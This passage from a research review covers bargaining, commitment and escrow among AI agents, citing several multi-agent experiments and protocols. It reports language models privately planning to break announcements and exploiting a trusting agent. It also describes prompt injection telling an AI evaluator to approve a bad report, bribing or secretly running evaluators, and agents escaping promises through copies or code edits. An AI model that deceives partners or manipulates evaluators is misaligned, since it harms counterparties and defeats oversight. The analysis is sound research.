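In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had different models play each other: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Every combination of models played four games in which each player gains by not cooperating: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, where two players name prices and the one who names the lower price earns a bonus. Each agent was again told to maximise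 its own points.

The researchers compared the plain games with several modified versions. In one, the same agents met repeatedly. In another, agents changed partners each round but could see the new partner's recent record, and sometimes the records of that partner's earlier partners. A third let agents delegate to a mediator that followed a published rule. A fourth let them sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what each did.

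Theory left open who would choose the mediator's rule or the contract's terms. Here every agent proposed one and voted for all the proposals it found acceptable, and a random draw broke ties. Agents could still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator or to sign the winning contract. No agent gained by proposing first, so the vote worked rather like a sealed bid.

On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when all agents defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps, as if users kept switching to the better performers.

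| | Average payoff | Average after models compete for users |
|---|---|---|
| Plain game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partners repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners with a visible record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| New partners, with their partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the plain games, the newer models nearly always defected. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts, repetition and the fuller record can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the theory alone does not explain why their results differed so much. Much of the difference between mediators and contracts came from the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". Once the simulation had removed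 models that played badly, mediators and contracts did equally well.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80 and 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for every agent to delegate to them. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, so one competent designer was often enough for the group to agree on a mediator.

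Contracts raised the agents' total earnings, but the agents did not share them equally. Gemini without step-by-step reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other agents paid it. Claude averaged 0.56, and the researchers describe it as sometimes overly nice. Claude's earnings varied widely between games, so its average is imprecise.

These agents had an easier task than two parties racing to commit. Full cooperation gave every player the same payoff in all four games, so there was an obvious fair outcome. The experiment also assumed perfect enforcement. It included no agents trained to exploit the others, which Tewolde and colleagues leave for later work, and no games in which agents read each other's programs, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied in 2025.

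### Announcements that bind nobody

When nothing enforces a promise, the same model may keep it in one situation and break it in another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended action to the group, and then chose what to do. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and repeated each set-up 20 times.

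When all the agents in a group were the same model, GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 97 per cent of the time in one game and 15 per cent in another. Claude's rate ranged from 0 to 62 per cent across games, and Llama's from 10 to 99 per cent. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had already planned over 90 per cent of the breaches privately. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, having planned fewer than 5 per cent of its breaches.

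The instructions may have raised these rates, because they required each agent to state separately what it planned to do and what it would announce, and specified that the final choice was private. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the written plans may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Agents sometimes broke their announcements without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Each gets 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Groups of Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal, then ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 on average. GPT-5.2 agents also broke nearly all their announcements, but they did so by ordering the expensive meal, and they earned 2.

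At least some members of mixed groups did worse. In the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 on average, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Llama tended to rely on the others' announcements of a cheap order and order the cheap meal itself, but the others ordered the expensive meal whatever Llama had announced.

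The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after reading everyone else's announcements. Its earnings fell to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and to −0.10 among Claude agents. In Schelling's examples, a party gains by moving first only if its commitment is real, but an empty announcement can work just as well against an agent that believes it. The gaps lasted for all ten rounds, although every agent could see afterwards who had lied.

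The gaps between models were much larger in the diner's dilemma than in the other games, because a cooperative agent's loss in the diner's dilemma goes directly to the other players. Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other even in that game. Both began by falsely promising cheap orders, and by the fourth round both truthfully announced expensive ones.

### Simultaneous demands and chicken

The Nash demand game is closer to a commitment race because players make their claims simultaneously. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including this one. When models played each other, their average claims ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the total. Anthropic's models claimed 32 to 41 per cent, and OpenAI's newest models claimed more.

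With average claims this low, most pairs of models would probably make compatible demands, though averages can hide individual clashes. But if two agents each claim 36 per cent, 28 per cent of the money goes to nobody. An opponent that could predict such a modest claim could demand over 60 per cent and still get paid.

How much a model claimed was only weakly related to how cooperative it was elsewhere. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They also changed sharply between versions from the same developer, falling among OpenAI's smaller models from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. An agent that relies on predicting its partner's behaviour could therefore badly mispredict it after a routine upgrade to the partner's model.

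The study also included two versions of chicken, the game of the two drivers at the bridge, but Affonso combined them with two games about communication in a single index of risk-taking. Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on that index, which suggests caution, but the index doesn't show how often two models would both refuse to give way.

The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, and only once in each setting, so the study has no games between two of these models. The paper's trial counts also conflict, with 51,906 reported overall but 54,560 for one of its two parts. The large differences between models probably hold despite this discrepancy, but small ones may not.

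### Races to commit and final-offer arbitration

The experiments by Wyse, Tewolde, Shi, Affonso and their colleagues did not include a race to commit. Contracts took effect only if both sides agreed, announcements were not binding, and players in the demand game and in chicken could not lock in a choice and show it to the other player. We can therefore learn a good deal from the results about protecting agents from being cheated, but very little about the pressure to move first.

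A direct test would not be hard to build. Two agents could play chicken, with each able to lock in "straight" visibly and irrevocably at any moment. Researchers could vary how soon each agent learns of the other's lock, and compare how often the agents crash with how often they crash when both must submit sealed choices. If Kokotajlo is right, agents that predict each other better should lock in earlier.

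None of the four experiments used final-offer arbitration either. Dickinson's design would suit language models because the bargainers exchange only numbers. It would test whether models' final offers stay apart as theory predicts, and whether models are as optimistic about the award as his students were. Copies of one model might be less optimistic, because they should form similar estimates of the award from the same information.

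### Escrow with an evaluator

Outside the laboratory, developers have concentrated on payment. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that handle money, describes an escrow system called the Agent Commerce Protocol. The system belongs to Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating and trading AI agents, and runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A program on the ledger can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, without a bank or escrow company.

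Suppose Ann's agent hires Bob's agent to write a market report for 100. The exchange has four steps:

1. The two agents negotiate and sign a record of what they have agreed.
2. Ann's agent pays 100 into escrow, and Bob's agent delivers the report into escrow as well.
3. A third agent, called the evaluator, checks the report against the agreed terms.
4. If the evaluator approves, Bob's agent gets the money. If not, the money goes back to Ann's agent.

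The evaluator acts as a small-scale arbitrator because it judges whether the report is good enough, which fixed rules can't settle. Of the arrangements described here, it comes closest to an AI arbitrator already handling real payments.

A dishonest agent can also bribe the evaluator. Suppose the report would cost Bob 60 to produce properly, so honest work earns him 40. If he submits rubbish and the evaluator approves it, he is paid the full 100, so he gains from any bribe below 60. Suppose the evaluator earns 2 per job and expects to lose 20 later jobs if it becomes known for bad decisions. It then gains from any bribe above 40. A bribe of 50 would therefore benefit both of them at Ann's expense. The risk grows with the value of the job unless the evaluator's fee, or something else it stands to lose, grows too.

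Bob may not need to bribe the evaluator if he secretly runs it himself. Mao and colleagues note that one operator can create many agent identities and use them to build false reputations. A digital signature proves that a message came from a particular account, but not who owns the account. Ann could ask for three evaluators, but this helps only if three different people control them.

A language model can also be tricked by prompt injection, which the survey describes as one agent hiding instructions in text that another agent will read. For example, Bob could hide a line in his report telling the evaluator to approve it. Evaluators built on the same model might all be fooled by the same line, so adding more of them would give less protection than one might expect. The judge in CT-Bench made few mistakes, but the tests did not reward agents for deceiving it.

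These attacks are plausible, but the evidence for them in escrow systems is thin. Mao and colleagues list twelve ways that a weakness in one part of such a system can cause losses in another, and they rate collusion against escrow as one of the three most speculative. The sources they list as direct support are documents about the escrow systems, not reports of a theft.

### Working systems and drafts

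In March 2026, Crapis and colleagues proposed a general version of this escrow, called ERC-8183, as a standard for the Ethereum blockchain. It has the same roles of client, provider and evaluator, and developers can add rules such as payment in stages. To justify the standard, its designers cited an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in payments between agents on Virtuals' platform that had no escrow or verification.

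The next table draws mainly on the survey's account of what was running in early 2026. The last entry is a later proposal.

| System | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo | Single payments, and prepaid sessions backed by escrow | Running on Tempo's blockchain |
| x402, started by Coinbase | Immediate payment for data and online services | In early use, not yet standardised |
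| Agent Commerce Protocol | Escrow with an evaluator | Running, but only on Virtuals' platform |
| ERC-8183 | A general standard for escrow with an evaluator | Draft, with little use so far |
| OKX Agent Payments Protocol | Several kinds of payment, with escrow and dispute handling | Newly announced, with escrow and disputes still to come |
| Agentic Settlement Protocol, from XDC AI | Escrow with refunds and time limits | Draft of August 2026, with no measured results |

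Mao and colleagues consider the Machine Payments Protocol the most mature of the protocols they cover. In its prepaid sessions, the buyer's agent puts money into escrow and then signs a small voucher each time it uses the service. The exchange therefore happens in instalments, and the deposit assures the seller that each voucher is worth something.

x402 takes the opposite approach, with no holding period at all. An agent asks a website for data, receives a price, pays and gets the data. The payment is final, so the buyer has to go first and trust the seller. That may be acceptable when each payment is tiny and the buyer can go elsewhere next time. The project reports hundreds of millions of payments, but this is its own claim, and it says nothing about how many buyers got what they paid for.

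### Refunds and disputes

Larger purchases need a way to hold the money until the seller delivers. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad's *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) sets out detailed rules for this. All three work for XDC AI, which would also run the system, so the paper is a vendor's proposal rather than an independent assessment.

The design builds on an escrow program that Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025. The buyer's agent authorises a payment, and the money moves into escrow. An operator either releases it to the seller after delivery or returns it to the buyer. If the operator does neither before a deadline, the buyer can take the money back without anyone's help.

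The protocol sets a deadline for the seller to confirm. It must be early enough for even the slowest payment to go through before the buyer can reclaim the money. Suppose a hotel confirms a room at 5.45 p.m. and the payment takes ten minutes. If the buyer could reclaim the money at 5.50, the hotel might give up the room and receive nothing. The escrow program itself rejects any payment for a confirmation dated after the deadline.

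The buyer's agent also commits to all the terms at once. Its authorisation contains a hash of the whole offer, including the price, deadlines, refund rules and period for raising a challenge, so the escrow program would reject any later change.

After the seller has been paid, the buyer can still get a full or partial refund during a fixed period. The seller's booking or order system calculates the refund, for example under a hotel's cancellation rules. If the seller's account is empty, the operator may have to cover the refund, so the design limits how much each seller can owe. The protocol allows a challenge period and an optional arbitrator for disputes over whether the seller delivered.

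Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge how much this depends on the operator. The operator signs a receipt stating that the seller's system reported a delivery, but the receipt doesn't prove that it took place. If the operator wrongly releases the money from escrow, the buyer must rely on a challenge or a refund.

The operator can also delay. Until the deadline, it alone decides whether to pay the seller or return the money, like the stockbroker who could complete or cancel a sale while her customer waited. It can't send the money to itself or to a stranger, but an operator with a stake in the seller's business could hold a buyer's funds until it saw whether a better offer for the room came in. The buyer can reclaim the money once the deadline passes, which limits how long the operator can wait. A shorter deadline therefore protects the buyer better, provided the seller still has enough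 time to confirm and collect the payment.

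## Which features hold when the parties commit instantly and predict each other

Escrow between today's AI agents mainly guards against broken promises. Future agents might be able to bind themselves instantly and irrevocably, and to predict each other's choices by reading code or running copies. No such agents exist yet, so we can only infer which human institutions would still work for them from theory and from experience with people.

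### Sealed offers

A sealed offer protects a party only while the other side can't work out what it contains. Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a sealed claim on 100, as in the Nash demand game. Bob runs an exact copy of Ann's program, so he knows her claim before he makes his own. If she plans to claim 36, as some language models do in this game, he claims the remaining 64 even though her claim is sealed.

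If Ann knows about the copy, she can do better by claiming 99, because Bob will foresee this and settle for 1. She gets as much as if she had announced a binding claim first, so this time sealing the claims doesn't protect Bob. If each can predict the other, neither claim comes first, and the advantage probably goes to whichever agent stops predicting and settles on a figure.

Randomness limits what a predictor can learn. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent who can foresee its random draws wins every game, but one who learns only the probabilities gains nothing. A sealed choice therefore still works if it comes from a random source that nobody can predict. Ann and Bob could then still decide who gets an indivisible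 item by each writing down 1 or 2.

Being unpredictable helps less when Ann and Bob are dividing 100. If Ann tosses a coin to decide whether to claim 40 or 60, Bob's best claim is 40, since a claim of 60 would succeed only half the time and earn him 30 on average. Ann then averages 50, but she could have had 60 by claiming it predictably.

### Submission windows

A fixed window for submissions should still remove the value of speed, as batch auctions do, but it doesn't stop agents from committing before it opens, so they race to do that instead. Suppose Ann visibly alters her program the day before so that it can only claim 80. Bob's best claim is then 20. But if Bob has done the same without knowing about Ann's change, both get nothing.

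Opening the window sooner may not solve this, because choosing an agent is also a strategic move. *AI Mediators* (2025) models this choice as a separate game, in which each party picks an agent based on how it expects the agents to do against each other. A party could gain an advantage at that stage by training its agent to be stubborn.

One possible remedy is to agree on a procedure before anyone knows what the dispute will be, as parties do in arbitration clauses. Another is to make early commitments revocable, as the gastroenterology societies did when they let doctors back out of jobs they had accepted early.

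### The Boomerang protocol

The Boomerang protocol applies the second remedy to AI agents. The agents would publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, that records when each one arrived. A commitment binds only after a fixed delay. Before then, its owner decides whether to keep or revoke it, and submits the decision as a hash so that nobody can read it. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other agent's commitment becomes final first.

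The protocol's worked example is a game of chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, a driver who swerves gets −20, and both get −100 if they crash. The delay is one minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Ann publishes a commitment to go straight |
| 0:02 | Bob hasn't seen it yet and publishes the same commitment |
| 0:53 | Bob submits a hidden decision to revoke his commitment if Ann keeps hers |
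| 0:55 | Ann submits a hidden decision to keep her commitment |
| 1:01 | Ann's delay ends |
| 1:02 | Bob's delay ends |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision |
| 1:07 | Ann reveals hers, so her commitment binds, Bob's lapses and he swerves |

If the commitments had been binding immediately, the drivers could not have avoided a crash after 0:02. Bob has a good reason to make his decision conditional. If Ann revokes her commitment, he gets 10 whether or not he does, and if she keeps it, he gets −20 instead of −100.

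Bob would do better still if he could scare Ann into revoking her commitment. Let *u* be the probability she assigns to his going straight whatever she does. She expects 10 − 110*u* from keeping her commitment and −20 from revoking it and swerving, so she revokes if *u* is above about 27 per cent. To prevent Bob from proving his decision early, the protocol lets anyone who knows a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment, so Bob can't safely show his decision to Ann.

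Another rule lets the drivers improve on their hasty commitments. At 0:37, Bob can offer to stop, to admit publicly that Ann is the tougher driver and to pay her 1 if she revokes her commitment. This lets her decision depend on his, even though his becomes final later. If she accepts, she gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob gets −1 instead of −20.

The protocol's author admits that proxies could defeat the secrecy rule. Bob could announce that he will never revoke, then pay a proxy to hash and submit that decision for him. If the proxy has a reputation for following instructions and keeps the details of the hash secret, Ann believes the announcement but can't prove that she knows the decision. The author leaves open how to stop this.

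Accurate prediction would make the problem worse. If Ann can read Bob's program and see that it never revokes, he doesn't need a proxy. The protocol also governs only the shared system, so an agent that can bind itself by editing its own code can avoid the delay. The protocol therefore seems better suited to agents that commit quickly than to agents that also predict each other well.

### Predictable arbitrators

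In final-offer arbitration, the predicted gap between the two sides' offers is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the arbitrator's preferred award, so the gap shrinks as the award becomes easier to predict. If both sides can predict it exactly, they both offer what the arbitrator would choose, and they may as well settle without a hearing. Neither side would then hold out because it was too optimistic about the award, as seems to have happened in many disputes in laboratory experiments.

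Committing early would also be a disadvantage with a predictable arbitrator. Suppose everyone knows that the arbitrator thinks 100 is the right wage, and a union has bound itself to ask for 120. The employer can offer 81 and win, because 81 is closer to 100. Final-offer arbitration seems to benefit more from accurate prediction than any other feature considered here.

But the two sides may then fight over who arbitrates. If one candidate would award 110 and another 90, choosing between them means settling the same dispute over 20. The parties could draw the arbitrator at random from an agreed panel after they submit their offers, which would restore some uncertainty and therefore a gap between the offers. If the arbitrator is an AI system, a party with a copy of it could also test thousands of versions of its argument and submit the most persuasive one.

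Agents may also race over which institution to use, each committing early to accept only the procedure that favours it. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that just making more AI delegates available in a market can drastically change both the parties' payoffs and the regulatory outcome. Agreeing on the institution before anyone knows whom it favours would reduce this problem, but agents that first meet during a dispute can't do that.

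### Checking promises and enforcing them

Prediction should make conditional promises easier to check, because one agent can test how another's program responds before relying on the promise. Kovařík and colleagues show that randomness can undo this benefit. In their example, Ann can pay $2,000 to simulate Bob's robot before deciding whether to lend it $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Ann and Bob each gain $20,000, but if it defects, Bob keeps the $100,000.

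If the simulation reveals exactly what Bob's robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which Ann and Bob both do better than they would without the simulation. In that equilibrium, Ann sometimes skips the simulation to save money, and Bob sometimes sends a robot that cheats.

Suppose the robot chooses at random and Ann can learn only the probabilities. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will lend as long as the robot cooperates at least 83 per cent of the time, because at that rate her expected gains and losses balance. Bob therefore has no reason to send a more reliable robot. But a robot that only meets this threshold leaves Ann unable to recover the $2,000 cost of simulating, so she neither simulates nor lends.

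Kovařík and colleagues found that simulation can help again if Ann also has a safer, less profitable way to lend. Bob then has to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time to get the full loan, and both profit if simulation is cheap enough. Randomness, which protects a sealed choice, can therefore weaken a promise. An institution might need to allow random choices in one part of a program and forbid them in another.

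AI agents' promises may be harder to enforce than people's, even though they are easier to check. Suppose Bob's agent promises not to bid against Ann, and would lose its good reputation if it broke the promise. Bob can start a copy under a new name and let the copy bid. The agent could also hand its work to a successor, or edit its code after Ann has inspected it. Promises backed by reputation or future dealings look weakest when they come from agents that can be copied, replaced or edited in this way.

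Promises backed by property should be easier to secure than promises about future behaviour. Money in escrow is already out of the agent's control, so it doesn't matter whether a copy or successor takes over. A deposit also works if it exceeds what the agent could gain by cheating. Securing a promise about future behaviour requires binding every copy, or controlling something that all the copies need.

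The same flexibility could slow a commitment race. An agent that can edit its code to make a commitment may also be able to undo the edit, unless something outside the agent prevents this. If it could, other agents would have less reason to believe the commitment.

### Why an agent might choose not to look

Programs that can read each other may still make incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for Ann and Bob. The first time slot is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0.

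Each side could send a flexible program, which demands its favourite slot but gives way to a program that always demands the other slot. If Ann thinks Bob has probably sent a flexible program, her best choice is one that always demands the first slot. Bob reasons the same way and sends one that always demands the second. Each program can read the other, but neither can change, so Ann and Bob never meet.

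Ann could instead wait and read Bob's program before choosing hers. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, allows for this in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). He divides bargaining into the phases before and after a time *T*, when both agents first know the single program the other has committed to. After *T*, the programs state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail.

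Before *T*, an agent can commit in stages, such as by ruling out accepting less than half, or delegating to a successor with particular values, while leaving the rest of its program open. It can also spend time preparing, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Suppose Ann wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. If Bob expects her to see an aggressive commitment and adapt to it, he has a reason to make one. She can remove that reason by closing her channel until her own program is ready. But Bob may do the same, and then both commit without seeing the other's commitment.

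No outside deadline sets *T* in this model. An institution with a fixed submission window would have to impose one and deal with the partial commitments agents made beforehand.

DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why looking at an opponent's program can leave a party worse off. Suppose Ann's program, registered on a trusted server, claims 50 from opponents who didn't look at it and 70 from those who did. Bob can safely get 30 by looking. If he claims 50 without looking, he gets 50 if the claims are compatible and nothing otherwise. Bob doesn't know Ann's exact figures, but if he expects these payoffs, he should avoid looking whenever he thinks the claims are more than 60 per cent likely to be compatible. He would then be accepting up to a 40 per cent risk of conflict to avoid being exploited.

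Bob could instead commit to a program that lowers its claim whenever the two claims clash. But any such program gives Ann a reason to claim more, so the same problem arises. Hiding the server's records of who looked might help, but DiGiovanni notes that Ann's program might be able to respond directly to whether Bob's choice depended on hers.

Agents that reason alike might avoid the problem by each treating its own choice as evidence of the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that this would work in general. Two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still differ in their evidence or in how they model the dispute. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide if the earlier disputes had lower stakes. He thinks it more realistic to expect several groups of agents, with similarity allowing accurate predictions only within each group.

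If DiGiovanni is right, better prediction technology won't necessarily mean that each agent knows what the other will do. But his model leaves out some things that might restrain the agents. It covers only two agents at a time, so reputation has no explicit role, and it assumes that all commitments are fully credible.

### Replies to the commitment-race argument

Critics of Kokotajlo's argument say that an agent doesn't have to yield to a commitment just because it is credible. At the one-lane bridge, each driver gets 6 if both swerve, and Ann gets 7 if she throws away her steering wheel and Bob swerves. If Bob has already resolved to go straight one time in six when she does this, Ann expects about 5.8 from throwing the wheel away. That is less than the 6 she gets if both swerve, so even this small chance of a crash is enough to deter her.

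This works only if Ann takes Bob's resolve into account before she commits. If she has avoided learning about him, his resolve causes crashes but doesn't stop her from committing. Ann and Bob may also disagree about what deserves punishment, as in Kokotajlo's example of two AI systems with different ideas of fairness.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives a bolder reply. It argues that agents have no need to hurry, because an agent mainly has to commit before it reads the other's commitment, and it can think for as long as it likes before doing either.

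The post also proposed a way to keep small clashes from becoming disasters. Suppose two sides are dividing a pie of 100 units, and each commits to taking 51. Each starts with 50 and destroys whatever the other holds above 49. Each then destroys another half unit of the other's share for every unit its own share falls below 51. Each punishment increases the other side's shortfall and so leads to more punishment, but the losses shrink each round and the shares settle at 47 each. In the Nash demand game, the same claims would leave both with nothing.

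If both sides claim the same amount *c*, and *c* is more than 50, each ends up with *x* = (100 − *c*) − (*c* − *x*)/2, which simplifies to *x* = 200 − 3*c*. Each side gets 35 if both claim 55, and 20 if both claim 60. The extra punishment discourages greedy claims. Without it, a side could claim 70 at no risk, because it would get 70 from a timid opponent and still keep 49 against a firm one.

The author soon became less confident, and in a note dated 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately enough to be influenced.

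A commenter argued that refusing a rigid opponent punishes whoever decided to make it rigid, which discourages that decision. The author replied that this might be the better argument and described a possibly fatal flaw in the post's reasoning, which a second note acknowledged on 16 April. The flaw is that an agent could gain by yielding to opponents that had made themselves completely rigid before they could predict that it would yield. Yielding to them would not encourage others to become rigid in response, but these opponents would still have gained from becoming rigid early.

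The author became less certain that commitment races end fairly, but kept the narrower claim that graduated punishment can keep the losses small if commitments overlap slightly.

### Making disagreement less costly

Agents that can't always avoid incompatible demands may still be able to make the resulting conflict less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. One form is the surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017.

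Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units, each demands 60, and they will fight if neither yields. Each has an even chance of winning everything and would lose 20 in the fighting whatever the outcome, so each expects 30. They could instead agree to simulate the war and honour the result, without reducing their demands or agreeing on what is fair. Each would have the same chance of winning but avoid the losses from fighting, so each would expect 50.

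A surrogate goal diverts threats to something harmless. For example, Ann could design her successor to care about a worthless file slightly more than about her factory. A blackmailer would then threaten the file, and if he carried out the threat, Ann would lose nothing she valued. The successor must give in to such threats as readily as it would have to threats against the factory, or the blackmailer will threaten the factory instead.

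DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé build safe improvements from "renegotiation programs", which work in three steps:

1. The program checks whether the other side has also sent a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its ordinary strategy.
2. If both have, each works out what their ordinary strategies would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, the original result stands.

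In the scheduling example, both programs could replace a clash with the third slot, so each side would get 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents would choose programs that guarantee them at least the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this minimum as each side's least preferred trade. Under those assumptions, a driver at the one-lane bridge would get at least 2, the payoff from giving way.

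The guarantee adds nothing in the simple division of 100, because one efficient outcome gives everything to the other side, which leaves a party no better off than a clash would. It matters most when conflict would be worse than giving in completely.

Agents may also demand more when disagreement would harm them less. Ashenfelter and colleagues found that people had fewer disputes when disputes cost them more, and an agent that expects only a simulated war might demand 70 instead of 60. To prevent this, DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers requiring each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. To check this, the other side must work out what the agent's program would have done after such a refusal.

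The proofs assume that agents choose their programs independently and don't expect others to punish a willingness to renegotiate. Agents may also insist on different improvements, which brings back the problem they were trying to avoid. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use such improvements by default, but worries that hasty early commitments could rule them out.

### Language models as trusted mediators

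A language model could act as Schelling's mediator, who declares whether two sealed offers are compatible without revealing either. Older cryptographic methods can compare two numbers without revealing them, but a language model could also compare terms written in ordinary language. For example, two AI laboratories might each describe the conditions under which they would pause some kinds of training but continue safety research.

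One design runs the model in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program even from the computer's owner and can prove which program is running. Each party checks the model's code and instructions, then encrypts and sends its true limits. If the limits overlap, the model returns a possible deal. If they don't, it reports only that no deal is possible, and the environment deletes the submissions.

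This should make it harder for the mediator's operator to profit from what the parties reveal. The parties must still trust the hardware, and proof that a particular model is running doesn't show that the model is impartial. They may also have to stop each other from submitting many slightly different offers, since the mediator's answers could together reveal the other side's limit.

The design doesn't give either side a reason to tell the truth. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result applies however intelligent the mediator is, as long as the parties' values remain private. If the agents can predict each other's true limits, they can identify every worthwhile trade without a mediator, but they still have to agree on the price.

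The mediator also cannot undo earlier commitments. If Ann has already bound herself to accept no less than 80 out of 100, 80 is her true limit. An honest mediator will tell Bob that a deal is possible only if he accepts 20 or less.
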